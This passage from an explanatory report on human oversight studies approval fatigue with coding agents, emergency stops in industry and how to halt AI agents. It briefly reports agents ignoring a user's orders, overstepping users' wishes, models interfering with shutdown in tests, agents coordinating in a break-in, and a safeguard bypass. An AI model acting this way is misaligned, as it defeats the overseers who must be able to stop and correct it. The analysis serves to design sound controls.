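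These experiments show that the bias exists and can be large, but the percentages depend on the task. The students had little at stake, and in an hour or so they faced more failures than a good system might produce in a year. People might do worse when failures are rarer.

### When staff overruled the score

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. Call screeners there decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 they have had a tool that uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

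After the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the screeners had seen and done. In their 2020 paper, they reported that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

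A later study led by Hao-Fei Cheng (2022) found that if the county had followed the tool alone, the rate at which it investigated reports would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

Neither study shows that the screeners protected children better. De-Arteaga and her colleagues counted a score as an error if it differed from the one the tool should have given, but even the correct score could have been a poor guide to a particular child's danger. Still, the screeners clearly did not just follow whatever score the tool showed.

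The order of the work probably explains why the screeners differed from Skitka's students. Call screeners talk to the caller and read the family's records as part of the job, so they already have an opinion when they see the score. The students could have checked the gauges, but the aid gave them an answer before they looked. An employer can reproduce the screeners' order by showing the recommendation only after the overseer has recorded a provisional decision. This takes longer, which reduces the savings from automation.

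In a European Commission experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy followed an unfair system as readily as a fair one, which suggests a limit to this remedy. The fair system could reduce gender discrimination, but the participants' own prejudices still influenced them.

A call screener can notice that a score doesn't fit a particular family, but discrimination may be invisible in any one application. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. A reviewer who sees 20 qualified women and 20 qualified men will find about six wrongly rejected women and four wrongly rejected men, a difference that could easily be chance, so even a reviewer who judged every case independently would have trouble recognising the system as unfair. To detect the unfairness, somebody has to analyse hundreds of decisions together, and that person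 may need the authority to withdraw the system as well as to change individual outcomes.

### Approving what an agent asks

AI agents ask their users to make many small decisions. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask permission before it edits a file or runs a command. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect repeated requests with "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% approval rate fits this, but would also fit careful users and a well-behaved agent. If only two requests in 1,000 are harmful, someone who judges them all perfectly will approve 99.8%. The users in Anthropic's data refused about 70 in 1,000, presumably mostly because they wanted the agent to do the task another way. The approval rate alone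 does not show whether the harmful requests were among those 70.

Anthropic also published data in February 2026 on how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

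In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users move from the gate to the switch. They stop answering questions about harmless commands and step in when they see something going wrong, which may be a sensible use of their attention. But an agent that asks for permission less often also gives its user more occasions to interrupt, so a higher rate of interruption does not mean that users catch a larger share of mistakes. The users Anthropic studied were not a fixed group, and they were free to stop using the agent. Those who disliked it may have left before their 750th session, and those who remained may always have been more trusting. Anthropic was also studying its own product.

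Interruptions may also come too late. Stopping an agent after it has deleted customer records does not restore them. Anthropic's figures do not distinguish these interruptions from ones that come in time, such as when a person stops the agent over an awkward design and asks for another.

### Fifty needless stops

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and two of them are harmful. Its user is fairly good at the job, catching 80% of harmful requests and refusing only 5% of harmless ones by mistake. On average, the user stops 1.6 harmful requests and 49.9 harmless ones. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the 80% and f is the 5%, the share of stops that are useful is

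p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

which comes to about 3%, or one stop in 32. For half of all stops to be useful, the user would have to refuse no more than about 0.16% of harmless requests.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful action does. If each needless stop wastes two minutes, the 50 waste about 100 minutes in total, or just over an hour for each of the 1.6 harmful actions prevented. If reading a request takes ten seconds, reading all 1,000 adds two hours and 47 minutes, which raises the time per prevented action to about two and three-quarter hours. That is worth spending to prevent the loss of a company's database, but not to prevent a badly named file.

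The user also learns from these results. Somebody who finds that nearly every refusal was unnecessary will become less suspicious. If they then refuse only 1% of harmless requests but catch only 40% of harmful ones, then per 1,000 requests they make about ten needless stops instead of 50, and let through 1.2 harmful requests instead of 0.4. They will notice every day that the work goes more smoothly, but may not notice the extra harm for weeks. Pilots learn the same way when they continue unstable approaches and land safely.

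Changing which requests reach the user is usually better than urging the user to concentrate. Suppose software can approve 950 of the 1,000 requests because they only read files or work inside a sealed-off copy of the system, and that both harmful requests are among the other 50. The user then has only those 50 to read. With the same accuracy as before, the user still catches 1.6 harmful requests on average but makes only 2.4 needless stops, so two stops in five are useful.

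Anthropic has tried both kinds of filter. In October 2025 it reported that confining Claude Code to a restricted part of the computer reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. In March 2026 it introduced a second AI model that approves or blocks actions for the user. In its own tests, this model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake, far below the 5% in the example. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. A user who relies on the filter never sees those actions, so on these numbers filtering is better only if a tired person would have missed more. The benefit of a restriction that makes the worst actions impossible does not depend on that comparison.

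### What the work does to the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who hands more of the work to an agent gets less practice at judging it, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. The agent also produces more plans, tool calls and messages than the person can read, so the person looks for shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes the tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approval can teach later models that the wrong behaviour was acceptable, because model developers often train on people's responses.

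The paper recommends that developers add deliberate pauses at important points and design displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. It also recommends that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. These proposals are plausible, but this is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, short studies and users' own accounts. It does not follow a group of agent overseers to measure how quickly their performance declines. Pauses also have to come at the right moment. Adding ten seconds to each of 1,000 requests would add almost three hours of waiting and might produce more of the fatigue the pauses were meant to prevent.

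In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer they thought the system graded poorly. They also wanted to know exactly what their job was and to feel that they were contributing something. The researchers chose the time limit, so the frustration is not surprising, but many employers set similar limits.

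Better software can meet some of these needs. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and lonely, and they could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers then made six changes to the interface, which the tutors used for the last few weeks. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and they liked being able to share examples with one another.

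The tutors still doubted that their interventions mattered, with good reason. The researchers used the comments to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. A better screen could not have given the tutors more influence. Toyota's workers, by contrast, learn the result of pulling the cord within a minute or so.

The study does not show that the changes made oversight more effective. It had no comparison group, eight people are too few for a statistical test, and the researchers studied the tutors' experience, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. The tutors might have enjoyed the filter because it let them skip the dull conversations, including some with errors.

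### Counting the missed chances

To judge whether people use a control, we need to know how often they should have used it, and accident reports cannot tell us. Perez found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 AI incidents, but this doesn't mean that 80% of overseers failed to act. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, his analysis mostly identified a lack of legal authority or technical means. Incident collections also omit many cases in which someone intervened before harm occurred.

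The figure for unstable approaches is more informative because airlines record nearly every flight. They can count the approaches that broke the criteria, including the thousands that ended safely, and see what the crew did. A company that runs AI agents could do the same by having experts review a random sample of actions, including those that users approved without complaint. Governments that require human oversight could ask for these counts, though the policies in Green's survey did not.

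Counting would not show why a refinery worker stays silent. The worker may be afraid of the manager, may trust the experts, or may have heard so many alarms that another no longer seems urgent. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. An employer could promise one group that nobody will be penalized for a needless stop, tell a second what happened after each stop they made, and show a third fewer harmless requests. If the promise makes the biggest difference, better displays and filters are the wrong place to spend money. The employer would need to give each group planted faults as well as ordinary cases, and to count needless stops too.

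The MBTA could test its campaign by starting it at different stations at different times and checking security footage of every accident. It would need about 40 accidents before the campaign and 40 after it to detect a rise from 50% to 80% in the share in which a rider presses the button. If accidents are rare, that would take decades. A company with thousands of users could plant 80 harmless requests that look harmful among 40,000 real ones and get a result within days.

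## Does the stop reach the whole activity and leave it safe?

Once an escalator has stopped, the brake holds the steps still, and the only thing left to do is help anyone who was caught. But a saw blade keeps turning after it loses power, a chemical can keep reacting after the operators have gone home, and a bank may carry out a payment after its customer has shut down the software that ordered it. In such cases, harm can still happen even if an overseer notices the problem, understands it and presses the right button in time.

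Automatic protection can also halt one part of a process and leave another running. Whether a person or an automatic system triggers the stop, someone has to work out beforehand what the stop must include.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors and other parts that move the machine. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to a halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop halts the machine in the same way but leaves the power on.

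Category 0 is the simplest, since it works even if the machine's software has gone wrong. But the machine then coasts until friction overcomes inertia, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*. If a heavy drum spins 25 times a second and friction slows it by half a turn per second every second, it takes 50 seconds to stop and turns another 625 times. A motor that brakes ten times as hard could stop the drum in five seconds, but only if the motor still has power. Cutting the power is also dangerous when the motor is holding something up. A raised arm can fall on the person who pressed the button unless a brake or counterweight holds it.

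A Category 1 stop deals with both problems. The trade magazine Control Design recommends it for unstable loads that could fall over in an abrupt stop. But the motor controls keep running the machine for a few more seconds, and a fault in those controls may be why someone pressed the button. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has slowed down.

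Category 2 suits a robot that has to hold a heavy part in position during a pause. It is dangerous for anyone who reaches into the machine, because only the control system keeps the motor from moving. Lenze's *Stop categories*, from a German manufacturer of motors and drives, says designers must not use category 2 for emergencies. The standard's clause on emergency stops, which the motor maker JVL reproduces in a manual, allows only category 0 or 1. A designer therefore has to decide in advance whether a long coast or a few more seconds of power is the greater risk to people near the machine.

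### Shutting down a chemical plant

In a chemical plant, an emergency stop may switch off the equipment that keeps the process under control. A reactor whose contents give off heat needs stirring and cooling water. If someone cuts the power to everything at once, the reaction continues without either.

On Saturday 10 July 1976, workers at a factory near Seveso in northern Italy stopped a batch before it was finished because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the heating and the stirrer and left the reactor to cool by itself. According to the usual explanation, the hot upper wall of the reactor kept heating the surface of the unstirred liquid until another reaction began, which sped up as it produced more heat. More than six hours after the workers stopped the batch, a safety disc burst. A cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, drifted over the nearby towns.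 Nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease.

Perez calls the alternative a sequenced shutdown. For a process that gives off heat, the operators might first cut off the ingredients, keep stirring and cooling until the contents are too cold to react, then release the pressure, and finally switch off the pumps. Engineers build part of this order into the equipment. If the power fails, one spring can close the valve on the feed line while another opens the valve for cooling water, so the plant moves towards its safe state without a command.

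The law also treats a shutdown as work that people have to carry out. American rules assign the emergency shutdown of a hazardous chemical process to "qualified operators". When a federal court orders people out of a dangerous workplace, it must exempt those needed to shut the operation down safely.

In some plants, that work lasts for days. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The shutdown worked, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction ends. A reactor that had been producing 2,400 megawatts of heat still produces roughly 25 megawatts an hour later and 11 after a day. A tsunami arrived within the hour and knocked out most of the power for cooling, and all three cores melted. The AP1000 is designed to remove this remaining heat for 72 hours without an operator.

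### Protecting the trains behind

On a railway, the danger may be a mile or more behind the train that has stopped. The next train needs room to brake, and the distance grows with the square of its speed:

d = v² / 2a

A train that slows by half a metre per second every second needs about 720 metres to stop from 60 miles per hour and about 3,100 metres from 125. In 1898, a Metropolitan Railway guard had to walk three-quarters of a mile (about 1,200 metres) with explosive charges to protect his train, which takes about 11 minutes at a brisk pace. To protect it from a train travelling at 125 miles per hour, he would have to walk nearly two miles, or for about half an hour.

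Railways found faster ways to do his job. A driver can telephone or radio the signaller, who holds back the trains behind. The crew can also clip a wire across the two rails, which turns the signals protecting that section to danger without anyone having to understand a message or decide what to do. This works because the signalling system detects trains by passing a current through the rails, and the wire makes it register a train there.

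Stopping at once can also leave passengers in the wrong place. Perez explains that on current carriages, pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This makes sense in a tunnel, but passengers who pull an alarm expect something to happen. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and the doors stayed shut. About 13 people, including children, climbed out between the carriages and onto the track. About 100 passengers left a train in a similar way at Clapham Common in 2023.

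In both cases the alarm worked as its designers intended, but nobody told the passengers that the driver had received their signal. By leaving the train, they created a new hazard that stopping it did not remove.

### Lac-Mégantic

A stopped train can also be unsafe. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic.

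Two kinds of brake held the train. A hand brake works mechanically and stays on until somebody releases it. The air brakes on the locomotives needed compressed air, which slowly leaked away, so the engineer left one locomotive running to replace it. He set seven hand brakes, but Canada's Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the train needed at least 17, and possibly 26, to stay in place without the air brakes.

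The engineer had tested the hand brakes by trying to move the train. However, he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so when the train stayed put he had no way of knowing how little the hand brakes contributed. The train would remain still only as long as

H + A(t) ≥ S

where S is the pull of the slope, H is the force of the hand brakes, and A(t) is the force of the air brakes t minutes after the compressor stops. Suppose that S is 100, H is 35, and the air brakes start at 120 and lose one unit a minute. At the start the brakes provide 155, so the train passes the test easily. After 55 minutes they provide 100, and a moment later the train moves. If the engineer had released the air brakes for the test, 35 would have been too little and the train would have moved at once, while he was there to stop it. These figures are invented, but the order of events is the same.

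Later that night, a fire broke out in the running locomotive. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, following the railway's instructions. The railway sent a track foreman, who had no background in operating locomotives, to meet them. He and the firefighters discussed the train with the railway's traffic controller and then left, and nobody started another locomotive.

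The air leaked out, and the train began to roll just before 1 a.m. It reached about 65 miles per hour and derailed in the centre of the town at about 1:15. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters did what was needed to stop the fire, but this also removed what was holding the train. They could not see this from the locomotive, and the railway had not sent anyone who would have known. The train then stood still for most of an hour, which would have reassured anyone who looked at it.

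On 23 July Transport Canada, the federal transport department, issued emergency orders on securing trains. Railways had to protect the cabs of unattended locomotives from unauthorised entry and remove their reversers, the handles that set the direction of travel. They could no longer leave a locomotive unattended on a main track if it was attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. Trains carrying such cargo also needed a crew of at least two.

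The first two rules would not have prevented this accident, because the firefighters had permission to be in the cab and the train rolled without anyone driving it. The ban on leaving dangerous cargo unattended would probably have prevented it. In August the US Federal Railroad Administration issued an order that addressed the events at Nantes more directly. It required a qualified railway employee to check that a train was secure after emergency responders had been on or under it, before anyone left it unattended. In 2014 Transport Canada standardised how many hand brakes a parked train needs and required an additional physical means of holding it.

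### What an AI agent leaves running

An AI agent has no momentum, and in one respect it is easier to stop than a train. The model only produces text. If someone asks it to send an email, it outputs a request, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends the email. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this program a harness. Perez points out that somebody can stop the harness by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. The model did not follow Summer Yue's typed orders, but ending the program worked.

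The difficulty is with what has already left the program. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. If an agent sends instructions at a rate λ and the receiving system holds each for a time w before acting on it, the number outstanding when the agent stops is

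N = λ × w

If an agent orders ten payments a minute and the bank holds each one for half an hour, stopping the agent leaves 300 payments pending. The bank will still make all of them, while the agent's dashboard shows no activity.

If an agent has scheduled a job to run on a server every Monday, the server will keep running it even after the agent is shut down. Revoking a password may leave open a session that the agent has already started. Copies of the model are harder still to stop, because a provider can shut down its own service but has no control over versions that other people run on their own computers.

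The order of steps matters when stopping an agent, as it does when shutting down a reactor. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases, deleting each from the old one before writing it to the new one. If the company cuts off the agent's access between the two steps, a record is lost. Letting the agent finish the current record would avoid this, but if it is deleting records it should keep, it deletes more of them every second it keeps running.

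Programmers face the same choice as machine designers. They can end a program at once or tell it to finish what it is doing and close its files. By default, Docker, a widely used system for running software, tells a program to stop, waits ten seconds, and then ends it by force. This is essentially a category 1 stop with a timer. The length of the wait should depend on how much damage the program could do in that time.

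### The British guidance of August 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unintended or unauthorised activity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt an agent's activity immediately, including by restricting its network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model when necessary. The NCSC describes this as being able to "pull the plug", as quoted in CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

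Each of these cuts stops something different. Ending the agent's process leaves running any other program it has started. Cutting the link to the model prevents new decisions, but a script the agent has already written can keep running. Cutting the network prevents that script from reaching other computers. None of them cancels a payment the bank has accepted, so the business also needs to know which outside systems to contact.

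Much of the advice aims to limit what an agent can do, so that there is less to stop. Each agent should have its own identity, so that the company can revoke its access without locking out everyone else. Its passwords and keys should give it only the access its task requires and expire quickly where possible. Its network should block unapproved connections by default. DIGIT reports that, for particularly risky work, the NCSC considers an isolated, disconnected environment safest, with the tools and information already downloaded. An agent in such an environment cannot send out an instruction that stays in effect after the agent is stopped, but it also cannot do work that requires the internet.

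Passwords that expire, like valves that close when the power fails, don't need anyone to shut them off. If access lasts 15 minutes unless something renews it, anything the company forgets to revoke should stop working within 15 minutes. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that would run only while their authorisation was regularly renewed. Gulf News cites a similar default at OpenAI for its most severe monitoring alerts, where staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In those 30 minutes, the agent in the example could order another 300 payments.

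An automatic halt can also do harm if people depend on the agent. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the country's desalination plants. Halting the agent leaves the plants down for days and the population without most of its drinking water. He proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to keep a minimum service going, such as triaging patients or authorising payments, while an AI system is off. He finds no such duty in existing law.

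The agent must not be able to alter or disable its own stop. Some AI models have interfered with a shutdown in controlled tests, but Financial Express notes that this does not show they would defeat a properly designed mechanism in real use. Outsiders can also interfere. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

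An agent also should not stop for just anyone. Any passer-by can be allowed to stop an escalator, because a needless stop usually does little harm and gives the passer-by no other power over it. But Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

When several organisations run parts of the same activity, one of them may be unable to stop it alone. The Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in November 2008, looked for new instructions at a changing list of internet addresses. Security companies and the registries that manage such addresses voluntarily worked together to block them. One participant later said the group could not force anyone to do anything because members would simply quit. The group largely prevented the worm's creators from sending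 it commands, but millions of computers remained infected. Perez wants all the companies that would have to cooperate to stop an agent to agree on a plan before it goes into use. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree on technical access and assistance, but not on what they owe one another when the system has to stop.

### Withdrawing a model from everyone

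A stop can also reach too far. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies received the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5.

Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. The government's stated reason was a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

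The withdrawal therefore also affected Americans, whom the order did not cover, and defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find software weaknesses before attackers did. Nationality was a poor guide to the danger, since an American could presumably have got round the safeguards in the same way. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. If so, an attacker could switch to one of those models while Anthropic's customers lost the service.

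The government might argue that a broad stop is better than none when the danger is serious and no more precise stop is available. Outsiders cannot judge whether that applied here, because the government did not publish the order or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

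Regulators can be more precise if the manufacturer has built a way to restrict a single feature remotely. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas because of concerns about their Autosteer feature. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and owners could keep driving them. Whether the update restricted Autosteer enough is a separate question.

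### Perez's count of AI incidents

To find out how often anything stops a harmful AI system, Perez examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code every incident separately using the same written rules. They coded AI as central to the harm in 1,213 incidents. For those, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

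Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents (80%). In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it, such as the company that ran the system, a regulator, a court or a cloud provider. Technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the authority to require it or nobody had built the technology for it. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Courts in the United States kept using it for years after its inaccuracy and racial bias became known, although they could have stopped at any time. His example of missing technology is a security robot that ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016 because it could not detect the hazard in time.

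Which of the two was missing depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

This appears to support the organisational view for fraud, biased scoring and false information, and the case for better engineering where people get hurt. But "physical" covers more than the word suggests, since 18 of the 51 physical cases that lacked technical means involved chatbots, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice. Technical means were also missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted with little supervision, but only six of those 30 were software agents. The rest were nearly all vehicles and robots, so the figures provide little evidence about how to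 stop an AI agent.

Using language models made it possible to read every incident twice, but their agreement was only moderate. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on feasibility in 60%. Part of this is chance, because two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often agree by accident. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

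where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what had stopped the system, which implies a chance agreement of about 63%. The models therefore achieved a little under half of the possible improvement on chance. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32. The distinction between authority and technology is finer still, and Perez has no agreement figure for it.

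Two models can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from similar text. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed five. He had chosen difficult cases, so the error rate for the whole set is unknown but probably lower. He also set the rules for resolving disagreements after looking at those in 200 incidents, though before applying the rules to the full set. A more convincing check would be to have people code a random sample of 200 incidents without seeing the models' answers. If they disagreed with the final coding in 20% of cases, we would know the true disagreement rate to within about six percentage points.

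Some of the classification rules also affect the results. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, although he recognised that no technology can reliably screen them out in advance. If half of the 236 informational cases in the table belonged in the technical column instead, authority would be missing in 61% of the 632 cases rather than 80%. If all of them did, the figure would be 43%, and the main conclusion would reverse. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Perez counted Uber's suspension of its test programme after the death in Tempe as a stop, but not the shopping mall's decision to take its robots out of service within days.

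The largest uncertainty is how many successful stops the database leaves out. Suppose people stop 600 of 1,000 dangerous situations before any harm occurs. If reporters hear about half of the 400 that weren't stopped but only one in 12 of the 600 that were, the database will contain 200 cases without a stop and 50 with one. It will show no stop in 80% of cases, although the true figure is 40%. Perez acknowledges that successes that draw little attention are less likely to appear. His count is therefore better evidence about what was missing when things went wrong than about how often they go wrong.

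The coding also does not show whether the 241 stops were complete. It records what interrupted the system, so an incident counts as a stop when a company withdraws a chatbot, even if copies of the chatbot's output continue to circulate.

### Checking that the effects have ended

An organisation can check whether its stops are complete by running what Homeland Security Newswire calls a stand-down drill. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent can no longer get into any system and is no longer doing anything. The article adds that organisations should test agents as a team, because agents that were supposed to work separately communicated and acted together in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

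A company could run such a drill on a copy of its systems with a test bank account. Before the stop, it would have the agents submit payments that will still be pending when the stop comes, schedule a job for later, leave a login session open and start a second copy on another machine. Someone who did not know about these preparations would then stop the agents as they would in an emergency. The testers would check the bank, the server and the second machine for further activity, because the agents' dashboard could show none while all of these continued. They would have to keep checking for longer than the longest delay, so a drill that included a job scheduled for every Monday would take at least a week.

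As with the steps of an override, good results for each connection do not show that the whole stop works. A company that cuts off each of eight services in 98% of stops will cut off all eight in only about 85%, if the failures are independent. Testers should also try each safeguard without the others, which the engineer at Nantes failed to do with his hand brakes. If testers always cut the network and revoke the passwords together, they will not discover whether revoking the passwords works on its own.

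The results would show what to fix. If payments continue because nobody remembered that the agent had access to the bank, the company needs a better list of its connections and someone to keep it up to date. If the staff revoke everything correctly but the access lasts another hour, engineers have to shorten that delay. If payments go through faster than anyone could cancel them, stopping the agent cannot protect the money, and the company needs to set a limit beforehand on what the agent can pay.

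The drill should include the restart. Gulf News warns that problems can continue if a business restarts its agent before checking unfinished transactions and scheduled work. For example, the agent might find 300 unconfirmed payments and send them all again.

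## Can the people affected set the control in motion?

Only employees of the company that owns the agents would run such a drill. The customers whose money the agents move have no part in it, although a customer who has just paid the same bill twice may know about the fault before any employee does. If customers cannot trigger a review, they have to wait for an overseer to notice the problem.

Some people would leave the decision to halt a system to expert overseers. A railway engineer can tell which smoke is dangerous, and an analyst with thousands of files can find a bias that no single applicant could detect. If anyone could halt a system, pranksters, people who had misunderstood, and people who disliked a correct decision would halt it too, and everybody else would bear the delay and expense. Others reply that an overseer doesn't suffer the harm and may have an employer who saves money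 by ignoring it. They add that an overseer often lacks the one fact that shows a decision to be wrong, such as where a claimant worked last March, which the claimant would know.

A middle position is possible, because a control for affected people does not have to stop the system. Under California's refinery rule, any employee can recommend a shutdown but only the operator can order one. Similarly, a claimant could have the power to make an official review a case but not the power to decide it. The value of that power would depend on who has to respond and how quickly.

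### Two trains in London

The passengers who climbed out of trains at Holland Park and Clapham Common had already used a control, the passenger alarm. The alarm brakes a London Underground train only if part of the train is at a platform. Between stations, where passengers who got out could touch a live rail, it only alerts the driver. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates railway accidents in Britain, reconstructs the Holland Park incident minute by minute in *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014).

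On 25 August 2013 a train was pulling out of Holland Park when smoke entered it and a passenger pulled an alarm handle. The train had moved only about five metres, so the brakes came on and it stopped with part of the front car in the tunnel. The passengers had stopped the train within seconds, but they could not open the doors or find out whether anyone was coming.

The driver used the alarm's intercom to ask what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he heard "fight". In almost three minutes, passengers set off seven alarms. Each new alarm sounded in the cab at full volume, and the driver thought it was the same one repeating. The intercom connected him to only one car at a time, but he believed he had spoken to the whole train. When he walked back to investigate, he left his radio behind. Two controllers could see on their screens that people were climbing out, but they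 had no way to tell him.

The first passenger climbed out after 100 seconds, and the driver opened the doors just under four minutes after the train stopped. RAIB concluded that the passengers had been at virtually no risk from fire. They were in more danger from climbing between the cars.

Nearly the same thing happened on a larger scale at Clapham Common on 5 May 2023, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). This time the train stopped with two of its six cars in the tunnel, and the driver could not open the doors at the platform without also opening some in the tunnel. A station assistant who had hurried to the platform could have opened the doors there from outside. The rule book allowed staff to do this in an emergency without asking permission, but did not define an emergency, and the assistant had always asked, both in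 training and at work. The assistant radioed the station manager for permission and got no answer. The control centre told the assistant to open the doors 2 minutes and 21 seconds after that request. About 100 of the roughly 500 passengers got out by themselves, some through smashed windows.

When a driver acknowledges the alarm, a sign below the handle lights up with the words "driver aware". But only people near that handle can read the sign, and it doesn't show what the driver will do. London Underground advises drivers to explain the delay within 30 seconds when a train stops between stations. An announcement at 30 seconds would have come 70 seconds before the first passenger climbed out at Holland Park, and nearly two minutes before anyone did at Clapham Common.

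Neither driver understood the problem that early, but each could still have told the whole train that the alarm had reached the cab, that staff were coming and that passengers should stay where they were. RAIB's chief inspector, Andrew Hall, said that the passengers at Clapham Common "turned to desperate measures" when they got no suitable information and saw none of the action they expected. Nobody can be sure an announcement would have kept them on board. The only message some of them may have heard was an automatic one telling everybody to leave the station, which can only have made the locked doors more frightening. It began at about the moment the first passengers climbed out.

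Opponents of open access can cite the same two incidents. Staff at Clapham Common received reports of smoke or a burning smell every week, which often turned out to be harmless dust. If nobody had pulled the handle, the train would probably have reached the next station, where the driver could have opened every door. Instead it stopped in one of the worst places, and the 500 to 600 people on the train behind sat without power for about 40 minutes. The passengers who pulled the handle could not have known any of this.

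The railway had chosen to let passengers stop a departing train but had not prepared its staff for what would happen when they did. After Holland Park, London Underground added an exercise based on the incident to its drivers' training, then dropped it in 2016 when it cut the annual refresher from four days to one. The driver at Clapham Common, who trained in 2019, had never heard of Holland Park. *RAIB Report*, an April 2025 update from the rail regulator, listed two of the three recommendations from Clapham Common as still open (Stewart, 2025).

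### Robodebt

Passengers on a stopped train at least know that something has gone wrong, but people on benefits may find out only when they are told by letter that they owe the government money.

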